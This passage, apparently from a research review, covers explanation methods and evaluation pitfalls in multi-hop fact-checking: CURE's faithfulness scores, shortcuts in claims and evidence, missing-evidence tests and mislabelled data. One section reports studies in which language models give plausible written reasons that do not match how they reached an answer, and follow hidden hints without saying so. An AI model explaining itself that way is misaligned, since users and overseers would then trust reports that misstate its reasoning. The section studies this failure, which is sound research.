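The fidelity distance was also small, at 0.23, 0.27 and 0.32 respectively. The best of four other methods that explain a finished model, one based on integrated gradients, had distances of 0.71, 0.59 and 0.66. Unlike CURE, it is not trained to minimise this distance, so the comparison favours CURE. However, DiffMask, another of the four, also learns masks meant to preserve the model's output, and its distances were between 1.2 and 4.2.

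### The Noiselessness score

Si and colleagues introduced a score for how well a method avoids words from noise sentences:

Noiselessness = 1 − TRO-N / TRO-R

TRO stands for "token rationale overlap". To get TRO-R, one takes the share of words that the method kept in each rationale sentence and averages these shares. TRO-N is the same average for the other sentences. On LIAR-PLUS, Si and colleagues report a TRO-R of 0.4031 and a TRO-N of 0.1491 for CURE:

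1 − 0.1491 / 0.4031 ≈ 0.63

CURE kept about 40% of the words in rationale sentences and 15% of the words in noise sentences (all the others). These shares must come from the word mask before the intersection, because the intersection would remove every word of a rejected sentence. A method scores 1 if it keeps no words from noise sentences, 0 if it keeps equal shares from both kinds, and below 0 if it keeps a larger share from noise sentences. FRESH, a rival method, kept 33% of the words in HoVer's rationale sentences and 56% in its noise sentences, and scored −0.74.

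Noiselessness is a ratio, so it doesn't depend on how much text a method keeps. One rival kept only 0.42% of the words in LIAR-PLUS's rationales, about one word in every ten sentences, and 0.31% of the words in the other sentences. It still scored 0.26, higher than most rivals. Si and colleagues therefore advise reading Noiselessness together with the accuracy of the verdicts.

The 0.63 for LIAR-PLUS also depends on what counts as a rationale. In that calculation, the rationales are the sentences that CURE itself chose. The scores are lower when the dataset's labels decide:

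| Noiselessness | HoVer | LIAR-PLUS | PolitiHop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, with its own choice of sentences | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| CURE, with the labelled rationales | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| CURE trained without sentence labels | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Best rival, with the labelled rationales | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.15 |

Without the labels, CURE does no better than the best competing method on any dataset, as the middle rows show. On HoVer and LIAR-PLUS that method is LIME, which estimates each word's importance from what happens when different combinations of words are removed. LIME's explanations also have a serious weakness, because the model gives every claim the same verdict when it receives only the words LIME selected.

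Noiselessness measures whether an explanation looks the way it should if the model reasoned as the annotators did. If the model uses a noise sentence, a faithful explanation must include words from it, which lowers the score. A high score therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful.

The labels seem to have made CURE less faithful on PolitiHop, where its fidelity distance was 0.32 with them and 0.26 without. They reduced the distance on the other two datasets, with the largest drop on HoVer, from 0.35 to 0.23.

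### Choosing the right sentences and giving the right verdict

Si and colleagues also compared CURE with four methods that choose whole sentences. Pipeline scores the sentences and bases its verdict on the highest-scoring sentence alone. Information Bottleneck keeps as little of the evidence as it can while still predicting the verdict. Two-Sentence Selecting keeps two sentences per claim. Learning from Rationales trains on the labelled rationales, as CURE does. The table shows how well each method's sentences match the labels (F1) and how often its verdict is right (accuracy, in percent).

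| Method | HoVer F1 | HoVer accuracy | LIAR-PLUS F1 | LIAR-PLUS accuracy | PolitiHop F1 | PolitiHop accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 0.94 | 62.6 | 0.67 | 58.1 | 0.64 | 66.0 |
| Information Bottleneck | 0.62 | 56.8 | 0.38 | 62.5 | 0.42 | 68.8 |
| Two-Sentence Selecting | 0.69 | 53.7 | 0.43 | 62.4 | 0.43 | 65.3 |
| Learning from Rationales | 0.94 | 51.1 | 0.62 | 76.5 | 0.57 | 70.2 |
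| CURE | 0.94 | 77.0 | 0.68 | 82.1 | 0.69 | 69.5 |

A system can evidently learn which sentences people mark without learning to draw the right conclusion from them. On HoVer, Learning from Rationales chose almost exactly the labelled sentences but judged just 51.1% of the claims correctly, about the same as tossing a coin. Pipeline matched the labels just as well and judged 62.6% correctly. CURE matched them slightly less well (F1 of 0.938, against 0.942 and 0.943 for the other two), but its accuracy was 14 to 26 points higher.

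On PolitiHop, CURE's accuracy of 69.5% equals the majority baseline. Three of the other word-choosing methods have exactly the same accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.273. That is what a program scores if it always gives the most common verdict and is right about 98 of the 141 claims:

(2 × 0.695 / 1.695) / 3 ≈ 0.273

CURE's macro-F1 was a little higher, at 0.324 (0.346 in another table), so it did not give every claim the same verdict. But even with all the evidence, the frozen model was right about only 101 claims, three more than the majority baseline. CURE's clean rationales for PolitiHop therefore explain the verdicts of a model that barely distinguishes true claims from false ones. Fidelity is also easier to achieve for such a model, since its verdict would often stay the same whatever CURE removed.

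### What selecting every sentence would score

The F1 scores need a baseline too, because so many of the sentences in the common format are rationales. A program that selects every sentence has a recall of 1, and its precision is the share of sentences that are rationales. With an average of 3.37 rationales among HoVer's five sentences, that share is 0.674:

F1 = 2 × 0.674 / (0.674 + 1) ≈ 0.81

| | HoVer | LIAR-PLUS | PolitiHop |
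|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting every sentence | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| CURE | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

CURE improves on this program by 12 or 13 points on HoVer and LIAR-PLUS but by only about two on PolitiHop. Information Bottleneck and Two-Sentence Selecting score below it on all three datasets.

The two rows are not strictly comparable, because the baseline calculation pools all the sentences of a dataset, whereas CURE's F1 appears to be an average over claims. (On PolitiHop, its average precision of 0.66 and recall of 0.84 would combine to an F1 of 0.74, not 0.69.) Averaging over claims would lower the baseline. If half of the claims had one rationale among five sentences and the other half had four, selecting every sentence would score 0.33 on the first half and 0.89 on the second. The average would be 0.61, compared with a pooled score of 0.67. CURE's real lead is therefore probably somewhat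 larger than the table suggests.

On LIAR-PLUS, a system can also get a high F1 by selecting bad sentences, because a program probably made the labels. In the example about the Texas official, CURE got a perfect score by selecting exactly the two labelled sentences, including the useless "Click here for more" line.

### How people judged the explanations

Three annotators with experience in language technology rated CURE, VMASK and DiffMask from 1 to 5 on 50 samples. They judged how well the words each method kept led a reader to the correct verdict and to the model's verdict, and how free those words were of irrelevant ones. CURE scored highest on the first two criteria and on average. DiffMask scored highest on the third because it removes almost everything. The annotators agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88.

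Si and colleagues call the second criterion faithfulness, but it measures whether a person can guess the model's verdict from the words shown, not whether the model relied on those words. A person who reads "has not been fired" will guess that the model rejected the claim that a reporter was fired. That guess comes from the reader's own reasoning, so it will often be right even if the model reached its verdict some other way.

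In a further test, annotators marked the important words in the evidence for 150 HoVer claims. CURE's word choices matched theirs better than LIME's, with an F1 of 0.67 compared with 0.54. But the instructions directed the annotators to sentences already labelled as rationales, and CURE, unlike LIME, had trained on such labels. The annotators also marked only 20% of the words, while CURE kept about 70% of the words in the sentences it chose.

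One printed HoVer example shows how an explanation can look right when the verdict is wrong. The claim is that the plant Indigofera is not in the cypress family, Cupressaceae, that the trees in James Wild Horse Trap, a corral for capturing wild horses, are not in "another cypress family either", and that *Cunninghamites elegans* is an extinct species in this other family. The label and the model's verdict are both "supported".

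CURE removes the noise sentence completely and keeps the words that matter. According to those words, the trap consists of dead juniper trees, and both junipers and *Cunninghamites elegans* belong to Cupressaceae. The claim is therefore wrong about the trees if the "other family" is Cupressaceae, and wrong about the extinct species if it is a different family. Si and colleagues present the example as a success because CURE found the right words, but those words don't support the verdict.

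### Doing without labels

Si and colleagues note that their method needs labelled sentences, which makes it hard to use where few exist, and that the size loss can remove so many words that the verdicts get worse. The size loss also makes the results sensitive to the weights of the different losses.

An earlier method from the same group avoids the first limit. In *Exploring Faithful Rationale for Multi-hop Fact Verification via Salience-Aware Graph Learning*, Si, Zhu and Zhou (2022) treated the evidence as a graph and looked for a small part of the graph that preserves the model's verdict. One version removes connections through which the sentences exchange information, instead of removing words. The researchers tested it on FEVEROUS, with 20 pieces of evidence per claim, about four of which were rationales.

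Trained without rationale labels, this version had a rationale F1 of 0.80 and a verdict accuracy of 85.2%. Selecting all the evidence would give an F1 of only about 0.35, because little of it is relevant. Compared with the PolitiHop result, this is better evidence that a model's verdicts can depend on the same sentences people would choose.

In the same experiment, labels raised the method's rationale F1 from 0.70 to 0.86 when it masked both connections and pieces of evidence. Its choice of sentences became closer to people's, but the accuracy of its verdicts stayed at 82.1%.

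### Removing the sentences that a language model cites

Large language models can give a verdict and cite their evidence in one answer, so they don't need a separate network to extract an explanation. But they may also have memorized the answer during training. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that models can settle many claims without any evidence.

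A model that answers from memory should keep its verdict when the evidence is removed. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, using FEVER claims labelled "supported" or "refuted". A model read a document, gave a verdict and cited sentences. The researchers then deleted the cited sentences and asked again, repeating this four times. A model that relies on the document should switch to "not enough info", so its accuracy against the original labels should fall to zero.

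The table shows the share of the initial accuracy that remained after one deletion and after four.

| Model | Initial accuracy | Left after one deletion | Left after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.2% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 89% | 89% |
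| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with deleted evidence | 95.7% | 1% | 0% |

Removing the evidence hardly changed the most accurate model's verdicts, partly because every claim in its training came with sufficient evidence, so it never had to answer "not enough info". The model in the last row was trained on each claim twice, once with the evidence and once without, and learned to withhold a verdict when the evidence was missing. It lost only half a point of accuracy on FEVER, but on a set of climate claims its accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 84.5% for the model with ordinary fine-tuning.

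Deng and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models rely more on memory than on the evidence. Their figures support this better for Llama than for Gemini and Qwen, which kept almost none of their original verdicts after four deletions. Deleting sentences does not affect a model's memory, so a verdict that disappears only after several deletions may have rested on other good evidence in the document. The researchers acknowledge that such leftover evidence can blur the test. A model may also be more likely to answer that it cannot tell when few sentences are left. All the tested models are small or older, so the numbers may not hold for today's best systems.

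The same test would be harder to interpret on PolitiHop. If a model cites the sentences about the old video in the coronavirus article and those sentences are then removed, the model would be right to keep its verdict of "false", because the sentence about Muslims not being immune still justifies it.

Changing the evidence instead of deleting it gives similar results. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, had Llama 3.1 write supporting, refuting or neutral texts about a claim and used these texts to search for evidence. About half of the evidence retrieved was unique to each kind of text, yet the final verdicts changed little. Either the model relied partly on information from its training, or the different searches returned equally good evidence.

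*Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) describes a test on FEVER that keeps the claim and swaps only the evidence, which rules out the influence of a new claim. Versions of a small model that were given both the claim and the evidence were more accurate than versions given only the evidence, but they responded less to the swap.

### Are the written reasons faithful?

A language model can also explain its verdict in its own words. Deleting sentences isn't enough to check such an explanation, because it may give reasons that don't correspond to any one sentence. An alternative is to insert words into the input and see whether the explanation mentions them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a version of this test that Atanasova and colleagues published in 2023. A program puts random adjectives before nouns in the input. If an added word changes the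 model's answer but the new explanation doesn't mention that word, the explanation counts as unfaithful. If the answer stays the same, the test is inconclusive.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) extends the idea from words to concepts. It compares the concepts that most affect a model's answers with those its explanations mention. It found plausible but unfaithful explanations, and warns that these can make people trust a model too much. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists several tests of the reasoning a model writes before it answers: removing the reasoning, inserting mistakes into it, or replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the reasoning.

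The results give little reason to assume that a model's written reasons show how it reached its verdict. According to the review of earlier work in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), models often follow a hidden hint without mentioning it, including more recent models trained to reason at length. *FaithLens* (2025), which tests how well models detect unsupported statements and uses HoVer as part of its data, found that asking language models to explain before answering had little or no effect on their scores. This suggests that the explanations contributed little to the answers, although individual answers can change without changing a model's total score.

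*Lie to Me* (2026) notes that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a result from multiple-choice questions may not hold for fact-checking. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the existing tests are unsuitable for explanations that models write about themselves. A model's output can differ from one run to the next, so a single changed answer proves little, though repeated runs would reduce this problem. The request for an explanation can also affect the answer itself. This is more serious, because an explanation written under one instruction may not apply to a verdict given under another.

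### Reasons that are valid but different

A reader can check whether the stated reasons justify a verdict even if nobody can establish where the verdict came from. Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, did this for 84 false claims that each misrepresent a scientific study. They compared the explanations of three language models with those of expert reviewers on both the type of error identified and the argument for it.

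GPT-5's reasoning matched the experts' in 32.1% of the claims, Qwen3-32B's in 15.5% and Claude Opus 4.7's in 8.3%. These figures are low partly because the models did not always recognise that a claim was false. GPT-5 recognised this in about 75% of its attempts and Claude in 45%. But many of the arguments that differed from the experts' were also sound. Of GPT-5's 158 separate arguments, 19.0% matched an expert's, while 81.6% either matched one or passed a check for being grounded in the study, relevant to the claim and sufficient to reject it. The three models under test did some of this checking, so the 81.6% figure may be too high.

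Scores based on agreement with one set of human rationales, including CURE's F1 scores, can miss such arguments.

Some recent systems make the reasoning easier to check by dividing it into steps. *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on HoVer and EX-FEVER to write out which pieces of evidence lead to each intermediate conclusion and then to the verdict. The training rewards correct verdicts, a suitable length, and more pieces of evidence than intermediate conclusions. It does not test whether changing a piece of evidence would change the verdict, and despite the title, the researchers say they do not claim to have tested cause and effect. A reader can check the steps for mistakes but can't be sure that they produced the verdict.

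Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, tie the steps more closely to the answer. Their system answers multi-hop questions, including some from HotpotQA. A separate model checks each step against the supplied passages before the next one begins, and sends unsupported steps back for correction. Average accuracy rose by 8.8 percentage points. When the answering model checked its own steps instead, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%. The gain from outside corrections shows that at least some written steps affect the final answer, but not that every step does, or that the model would have answered wrongly without the passages.

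## Can a system score well without checking the claim?

A system can give the right verdict on many claims in these datasets without comparing the claim with the evidence. The wording of a claim, its length and the remarks of the fact-checker who wrote the evidence can all reveal the label. Researchers can test how much a model could gain from each shortcut.

### Clues in the claim

The simplest test is to train a model on the claims alone. Jiang and colleagues did this with BERT on HoVer, and the model gave the right verdict for 63.7% of the development claims, compared with 50% for guessing. The table compares the accuracy of this claim-only baseline with BERT's accuracy on gold evidence, in percent.

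| Input | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always the more common label) | 53.7 | 52.8 | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| Claim only | 57.5 | 67.7 | 63.6 | 63.7 |
| Claim and gold evidence | 79.8 | 83.5 | 78.6 | 81.2 |

With gold evidence, BERT scores 31 points above chance, and the claim alone is enough for almost 14 of those points. But a model that has the evidence may use it even for claims it could have guessed, so the evidence may have mattered for more than the other 17 points.

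Some of the clues probably come from how people and software altered the claims. Swapping names automatically can produce a claim that lists the *New York Times* among a director's film credits, and a model can learn to reject such a claim without looking anything up. Longer claims can contain more of these clues, which may be why the claim-only model did better on three- and four-hop claims than on two-hop ones. BERT was also pretrained on Wikipedia, so it may have recalled some of the facts, and the claim-only test can't distinguish that from using clues in the wording.

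The claim-only score is a better point of comparison than 50%. One version of HoVer's full baseline searched Wikipedia and judged 67.6% of the claims correctly, only four points more than BERT did with no evidence. All four sentence-selection methods that Si and colleagues compared with CURE scored lower than that BERT model on the same claims.

Pairing the same claim with different evidence also exposes this shortcut. VitaminC, a dataset built from Wikipedia edits, uses sentences from before and after an edit that changed a fact. The new sentence may contradict a claim that the old one supports, so a model has to read the evidence to get both right. HoVer has pairs of claims that differ by a word, such as "appeared in" and "starred in", but it doesn't systematically pair one claim with conflicting evidence.

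### Clues in the number of hops

The mix of labels in HoVer's training set also varies with the number of hops. The label "supported" applies to 72% of two-hop claims, compared with 41% of four-hop claims.

| Share of claims that are supported | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 71.8% | 53.8% | 41.4% |
| Development set | 46.3% | 52.8% | 49.2% |

A program could therefore answer "supported" for two or three hops and "not supported" for four. On the training set it would be right for

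(6,496 + 3,271 + 1,779) / 18,171 ≈ 63.5%

of the claims, without reading a word of them. On the development set, where the labels are balanced, the same rule would be right for

(521 + 968 + 528) / 4,000 ≈ 50.4%

The rule's 63.5% on the training set and the claim-only model's 63.7% on the development set are close only by coincidence. The number of hops is almost useless on the development set, so the claim-only model's score must come from something else.

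A system doesn't receive the number of hops, but it can estimate it from the claim's length, because claims with more hops are longer. But knowing the number of hops adds less than three points of accuracy over always answering "supported", which would be right for 60.7% of the training claims.

The balanced development set keeps this shortcut from raising the reported score, but a model may still learn it. A model that tends to label two-hop claims as supported will make extra mistakes on the development set, where most two-hop claims are not supported. This could help explain why the claim-only model did worst on two-hop claims.

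The shortcut works again if researchers test on a random part of the training data, because that part has the same mix of labels. Three quarters of the claims in PolitiHop's test set are false, so a system that labels every claim false is right three quarters of the time.

### When the evidence contains the verdict

For claims from PolitiFact, the evidence can contain the answer. In PolitiHop's example about the MSNBC reporter, one of the labelled rationales begins "This isn't accurate" and then adds that she has not been fired. A model that learns to connect "This isn't accurate" with the label "false" doesn't need the rest of the sentence or the claim. CURE's explanation included both parts of the sentence, so we can't tell from it whether the model relied on the fact or on the journalist's judgement.

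Sentences like this are in the body of the article, so they remain after the closing summary is removed. The annotation instructions may even have made annotators more likely to choose them. Ostrowski and colleagues told annotators to choose sentences that sum up the whole article while providing as much evidence as possible, and a journalist's conclusion sums up the article very well.

The problem also occurs outside PolitiHop. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) describes a set of 3,000 PolitiFact claims whose evidence may include the definition of the rating, a strong hint about it or the rating itself. In LIAR-PLUS, the justification for the claim about Donald Trump's donations ends with a near copy of the definition of Mostly False.

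To measure this shortcut, researchers can train a model on the evidence without the claim, so that it has nothing to check. *Automatic Fake News Detection* (2021) sets up this test for 13,581 claims from PolitiFact and 5,069 from Snopes, another American fact-checking site. The evidence consists of the text snippets from the top ten Google results for each claim, excluding results from the site that published the fact-check.

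That filter doesn't remove other websites that repeat the fact-checker's conclusion. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) therefore separates leaked evidence, which reveals the result of an existing fact-check, from the rest. On Snopes claims with unleaked evidence, a claim-only model did better than an evidence-only model. On PolitiFact claims, the evidence-only model did much better. This suggests that PolitiFact evidence often reveals the rating, but search results also tend to repeat the claim, so the evidence-only model's input may still have included much of the claim.

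Evidence that includes a verdict can still test useful skills. In a 28-sentence PolitiHop article, a system has to find the passage about the claim and work out what words like "this" refer to. The article may quote other people who call something false, and the system must not confuse their opinions with the journalist's. A system that does all this well could help match a repeated rumour to an existing fact-check. But it would not have shown that it can reach a judgement from the facts, as it would need to do for a claim nobody has checked yet.

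The existing experiments don't isolate the effect of sentences that state the verdict. In *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, DistilBERT did worse when given the rest of the article than when given the journalist's summary. But the journalist also chose the most important facts for the summary, so the verdict wording may not be the reason.

PolitiHop's multiple evidence sets would allow a cleaner experiment. Researchers could find claims that have one set containing the journalist's verdict and another containing only facts, then compare a model's accuracy on the two. If the model did much worse with only the facts, it would probably have been relying on the journalist's judgement.

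### Do models notice missing evidence?

A system that checks claims should stop answering "supported" when a necessary fact is missing. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues tested this in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022), using HoVer, FEVER and VitaminC. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) on claims with gold evidence. They then took claims that all three models had judged correctly and removed either a whole sentence of the evidence or an optional part of one, such as a date, a number or an adverb.

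For example, one claim is that North Vietnam existed from 1945 to 1978, but the evidence gives the years as 1945 to 1976. With the years removed, the evidence is only that North Vietnam was a state in Southeast Asia, which no longer refutes the claim. HoVer has no separate label for missing evidence, so the researchers used supported claims, and a model passes if it switches to "not supported" when information is removed.

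Three annotators judged whether the remaining evidence was still enough, and they agreed well (kappa = 0.81). The table covers only cases in which all three models kept their verdicts, with 200 cases in each row.

| Dataset and removed text | Necessary fact missing | Removed text irrelevant | Same fact found elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer, a sentence | 156 | 32 | 12 |
| FEVER, a sentence | 119 | 61 | 20 |
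| HoVer, part of a sentence | 55 | 139 | 6 |
| FEVER, part of a sentence | 51 | 146 | 3 |
| VitaminC, part of a sentence | 49 | 146 | 5 |

When all three models kept their verdicts after a sentence was removed from the HoVer evidence, people found the remaining evidence insufficient in 156 of 200 cases. Agreement among three models therefore doesn't guarantee that the evidence is complete. The 78% rate applies only to cases in which all three kept their verdicts, not to deletions in general, because the researchers chose equal numbers of cases in which the models all kept their verdicts, all changed them or disagreed. The models' agreement was far more reliable when all three found the evidence insufficient after a HoVer sentence was removed. Annotators agreed with them in 195 of 200 of those cases.

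Across the datasets, the models detected missing dates most often (63% of the time) and missing adverbs least often (21%). A date in the claim with no match in the evidence is easy to spot. In a claim that someone heavily revised a screenplay, "heavily" changes the meaning, but nearly all the other words still match evidence that lacks it.

Some of the failures come from the claim-only shortcut. When the models received no evidence, BERT still answered "supported" for 36% of the HoVer claims in this test, RoBERTa for 23% and ALBERT for 14%. On FEVER and VitaminC the share was below 4%.

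Atanasova and colleagues then added three kinds of examples to the training data to teach the models to recognize insufficient evidence. For the first, they removed a piece of the evidence and labelled the example "not supported" if two other models classified the remaining evidence as insufficient. For the second, they kept the full evidence and the original label but added a sentence that shares many words with the claim. For the third, they kept only that added sentence and labelled the example "not supported". The table shows macro-F1 on HoVer before and after this training.

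| Model | Ordinary test, before | Ordinary test, after | Deletion test, before | Deletion test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.8 | 81.9 | 58.2 | 75.0 |
| RoBERTa | 83.4 | 83.7 | 64.8 | 77.1 |
| ALBERT | 76.9 | 79.4 | 66.3 | 76.1 |

BERT gained 17 points on the deletion test but only about one on the ordinary test. Two models can therefore have almost the same score on HoVer but differ greatly in how well they detect a missing fact. After the new training, the models gave a verdict without any evidence for fewer than 1% of the claims in the deletion test.

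Irrelevant evidence is much easier to detect than a missing link in a chain of evidence. In a simpler test, Atanasova and colleagues replaced each claim's evidence with evidence for another claim that shared words with it. BERT correctly answered "not supported" for 97% of HoVer claims, even before the extra training.

The failure that Qiu and colleagues found after training on placeholder evidence also appears on HoVer, where a model's F1 for "not enough info" was 1.000 on new placeholders but 0.000 on claims with one hop of evidence missing. Training on unrelated passages was little better on the scientific claims in their main experiment. The model recognised only 22% of the 54 cases with relevant but insufficient evidence, and wrongly answered "supported" for 57%. Training on a mixture of five kinds of insufficient evidence raised the share recognised to 92%.

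Fine-tuning can also remove this ability. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, recognised 96% of the same 54 cases without fine-tuning, but only 1% after fine-tuning on placeholders. The 96% is partly due to the model overusing "not enough info", which it answered for 45% of all the test claims although this was correct for only 34%.

Systems have also struggled with real claims that have insufficient or conflicting evidence. No system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on these claims, according to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026).

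### Training on altered claims and evidence

If a model relies on clues in the wording, one remedy is to train it on counterfactuals, examples changed just enough to reverse the label. This is harder for multi-hop claims because a change in one sentence can break its link to the others. Zhu, Si and colleagues (2023), in *EXPLAIN, EDIT, GENERATE*, developed a method for HoVer called RACE:

1. CURE picks out the important words in the evidence.
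2. For a supported claim, a program changes names, dates or numbers among these words. It makes the same change in every sentence, so that the sentences still fit together.
3. A model trained on HoVer checks that the changed evidence now refutes the claim.
4. A text generator writes ten new claims that the changed evidence should support, using at least one important name, date or number from each sentence.
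5. The checking model keeps new claims that the original evidence refutes, and the program picks the one closest to the original claim.

In the Ford Fusion example, changing the model year in the evidence from 2006 to 2008 makes the original claim false. A new claim with the year 2008 fits the changed evidence but not the original evidence. When the evidence already refutes a claim, RACE keeps the evidence unchanged and writes a new claim that the evidence supports.

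The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy after training on HoVer with different additions. EDA makes random changes to words. The two versions of RACE use different sizes of the text generator T5.

| Added training data | HoVer | FEVEROUS | PolitiHop | SciFact | VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 69.4 | 48.7 | 62.8 | 67.1 |
| EDA | 82.6 | 68.2 | 54.6 | 62.8 | 59.6 |
| Claims written by ChatGPT | 80.1 | 69.0 | 44.5 | 60.6 | 68.1 |
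| RACE, smaller generator | 83.2 | 70.5 | 52.9 | 65.4 | 66.5 |
| RACE, larger generator | 83.2 | 71.6 | 47.1 | 62.8 | 67.7 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that RACE makes models more robust, but the gains are small and uneven. On PolitiHop, the smaller generator improved results while the larger one worsened them, and EDA's random changes did better than either. Skipping the changes to the evidence also improved the PolitiHop result. Zhu and colleagues suggest that political news is more about events than names and dates.

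The PolitiHop scores also look much worse next to a simple baseline. They all correspond to whole numbers of 119 claims, so the smaller generator's gain amounts to five claims. The 119 are probably the development set of 141 examples without the half-true ones, since HoVer has no such label. The full development set has 98 false examples. Even if all 22 missing examples were false, 76 of the 119 would still be false, and a program that always answered "refuted" would be right for

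76 / 119 ≈ 64%

The best of all the models that Zhu and colleagues tested, a version of RACE that also trained on the changed evidence, reached 57.1%.

Counterfactuals can introduce new clues. One original HoVer claim is about a 1994 romantic comedy in which Charlotte Coleman played Scarlett. In RACE's counterfactual version, Marmalade Atkins directs a 1948 comedy in which Reg Presley played Charlotte Coleman. Atkins is a character Coleman played, and Presley is a songwriter. If many of the new claims are this muddled, a model could learn to reject muddled claims instead of comparing claims with evidence. A claim-only test on the new training data would show whether this has happened.

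Zhu and colleagues report that 95% of RACE's new claims reversed the label, compared with 42% of ChatGPT's. But they measured this with a RoBERTa model trained on HoVer, and RACE had already used a similar model to discard claims that failed this test. Before this filtering, RACE's figure was 84%.

### When the label is wrong

A score can also mislead when the dataset's labels are wrong. Seo and colleagues looked for such errors in 1,749 examples from 14 verification datasets, including 300 from HoVer. Four language models judged each example. If a model disagreed with the label, three checks assessed whether its reasoning was complete, coherent and sound. People then inspected the 344 examples that passed. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all 1,749 examples) and 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%). In the other 68 cases, the model was wrong.

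Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of systems. The table shows macro-F1 for four of the nine systems compared, all from 2025 or earlier. MiniCheck is a small model trained for verification.

| System | Original labels | Rank | Corrected labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
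| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |

MiniCheck's fall from second to fifth place suggests that it had partly learned the labelling habits of the datasets' annotators. However, the correction method favours large language models, because it finds an error only when at least one of four such models gives an answer that differs from the label. Every correction therefore moves the labels towards a language model's answer, and a wrong label stays in the data if it matches all four models' answers. Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the ranking, but the other models may give many of the same answers.

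In the HoVer sample, the number of "not supported" claims fell from 150 to 133, while supported claims fell only from 150 to 148. This fits the trouble HoVer's annotators had deciding whether a claim was refuted or merely lacked evidence. Small differences between high scores on HoVer are therefore weak evidence that one system is better. If 5% of the labels are doubtful, a system with 94% accuracy may be no worse than one with 96%.

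### What to report with a score

Qiu and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports results on insufficient evidence should explain how the examples were made and give the rate of false "supported" and "refuted" verdicts. Together with the other tests, this suggests a short list of controls for any verification score:

- the accuracy and macro-F1 of always giving the most common label on the same claims
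- the score of the same model trained on claims alone, for each number of hops
- for evidence from fact-checking articles, the score of a model trained on the evidence alone, and the score after removing sentences that state the verdict
- how often the model still answers "supported" after one necessary sentence is gone
- accuracy on claims with complete evidence, separately from accuracy on the rest
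- the share of wrong or ambiguous labels in a random sample, including claims on which the models agree with the label
- for language models, a check for memorised test claims

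## How well do current language models do?

The best recent language-model system on HoVer has a macro-F1 of 78.5 when it is given gold evidence. Systems that must find the evidence themselves score between about 61 and 73, depending on the number of hops. Models that receive no evidence score between 55 and 64, compared with 50 for guessing. Scores from these three settings are not comparable, because a system with gold evidence skips the search, the step where HoVer's 2020 baseline failed.

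These scores come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Nobody seems to have published results on HoVer, LIAR-PLUS or PolitiHop for the strongest models of late 2026, and the older scores don't show how well those models would do. *OpenFC* (2026) tests GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but on other datasets. On one of these, QuanTemp++, GPT-5.4 without tools gave the right verdict for 44.1% of claims and recognised fewer than 1% of those with conflicting evidence.

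### Splitting a claim into questions

Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ReflectFact*, tested language models on all 4,000 claims in HoVer's development set and gave them the gold evidence. The table shows macro-F1. "Single prompt" means the model reads the claim and the evidence and answers in one step. The other systems all use GPT-4o mini and work in several steps.

| System | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops | Overall |
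|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, single prompt | 76.1 | 74.5 | 59.7 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, single prompt | 76.7 | 73.1 | 68.9 | 74.1 |
| HiSS | 75.5 | 65.1 | 66.0 | 68.2 |
| BiDeV | 80.1 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 75.2 |
| ReflectFact | 83.3 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 78.5 |

BERT did better than any of these in 2020, with an accuracy of 81.2% on gold evidence. (Accuracy and macro-F1 are usually close on this set because its two labels are equally common.) But this doesn't show that BERT reasons better, because it was trained on HoVer and could learn the annotators' habits and the clues in the wording, while GPT-4o mini had only instructions and at most a few examples.

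ReflectFact splits a claim into questions. On the three-hop claim that the Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season drives a Ford Fusion, it would work roughly like this:

1. The model turns the description into a question: who was Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season?
2. It finds the answer, Patrick Carpentier, in the evidence.
3. It puts Carpentier's name into the claim in place of the description.
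4. It splits the new claim into questions, such as whether Ford introduced the Fusion for model year 2006 and whether Carpentier drives one in the Sprint Cup Series, and answers each from the evidence.
5. It reads the claim together with the answers and gives a verdict.

The third step can hide an error. In an example from the ReflectFact paper, a model replaces the phrase "a 2017 American black comedy crime film" in a claim with the title *War Dogs*. The film came out in 2016, so the claim is wrong about the year, but the replacement removes the year before it is checked.

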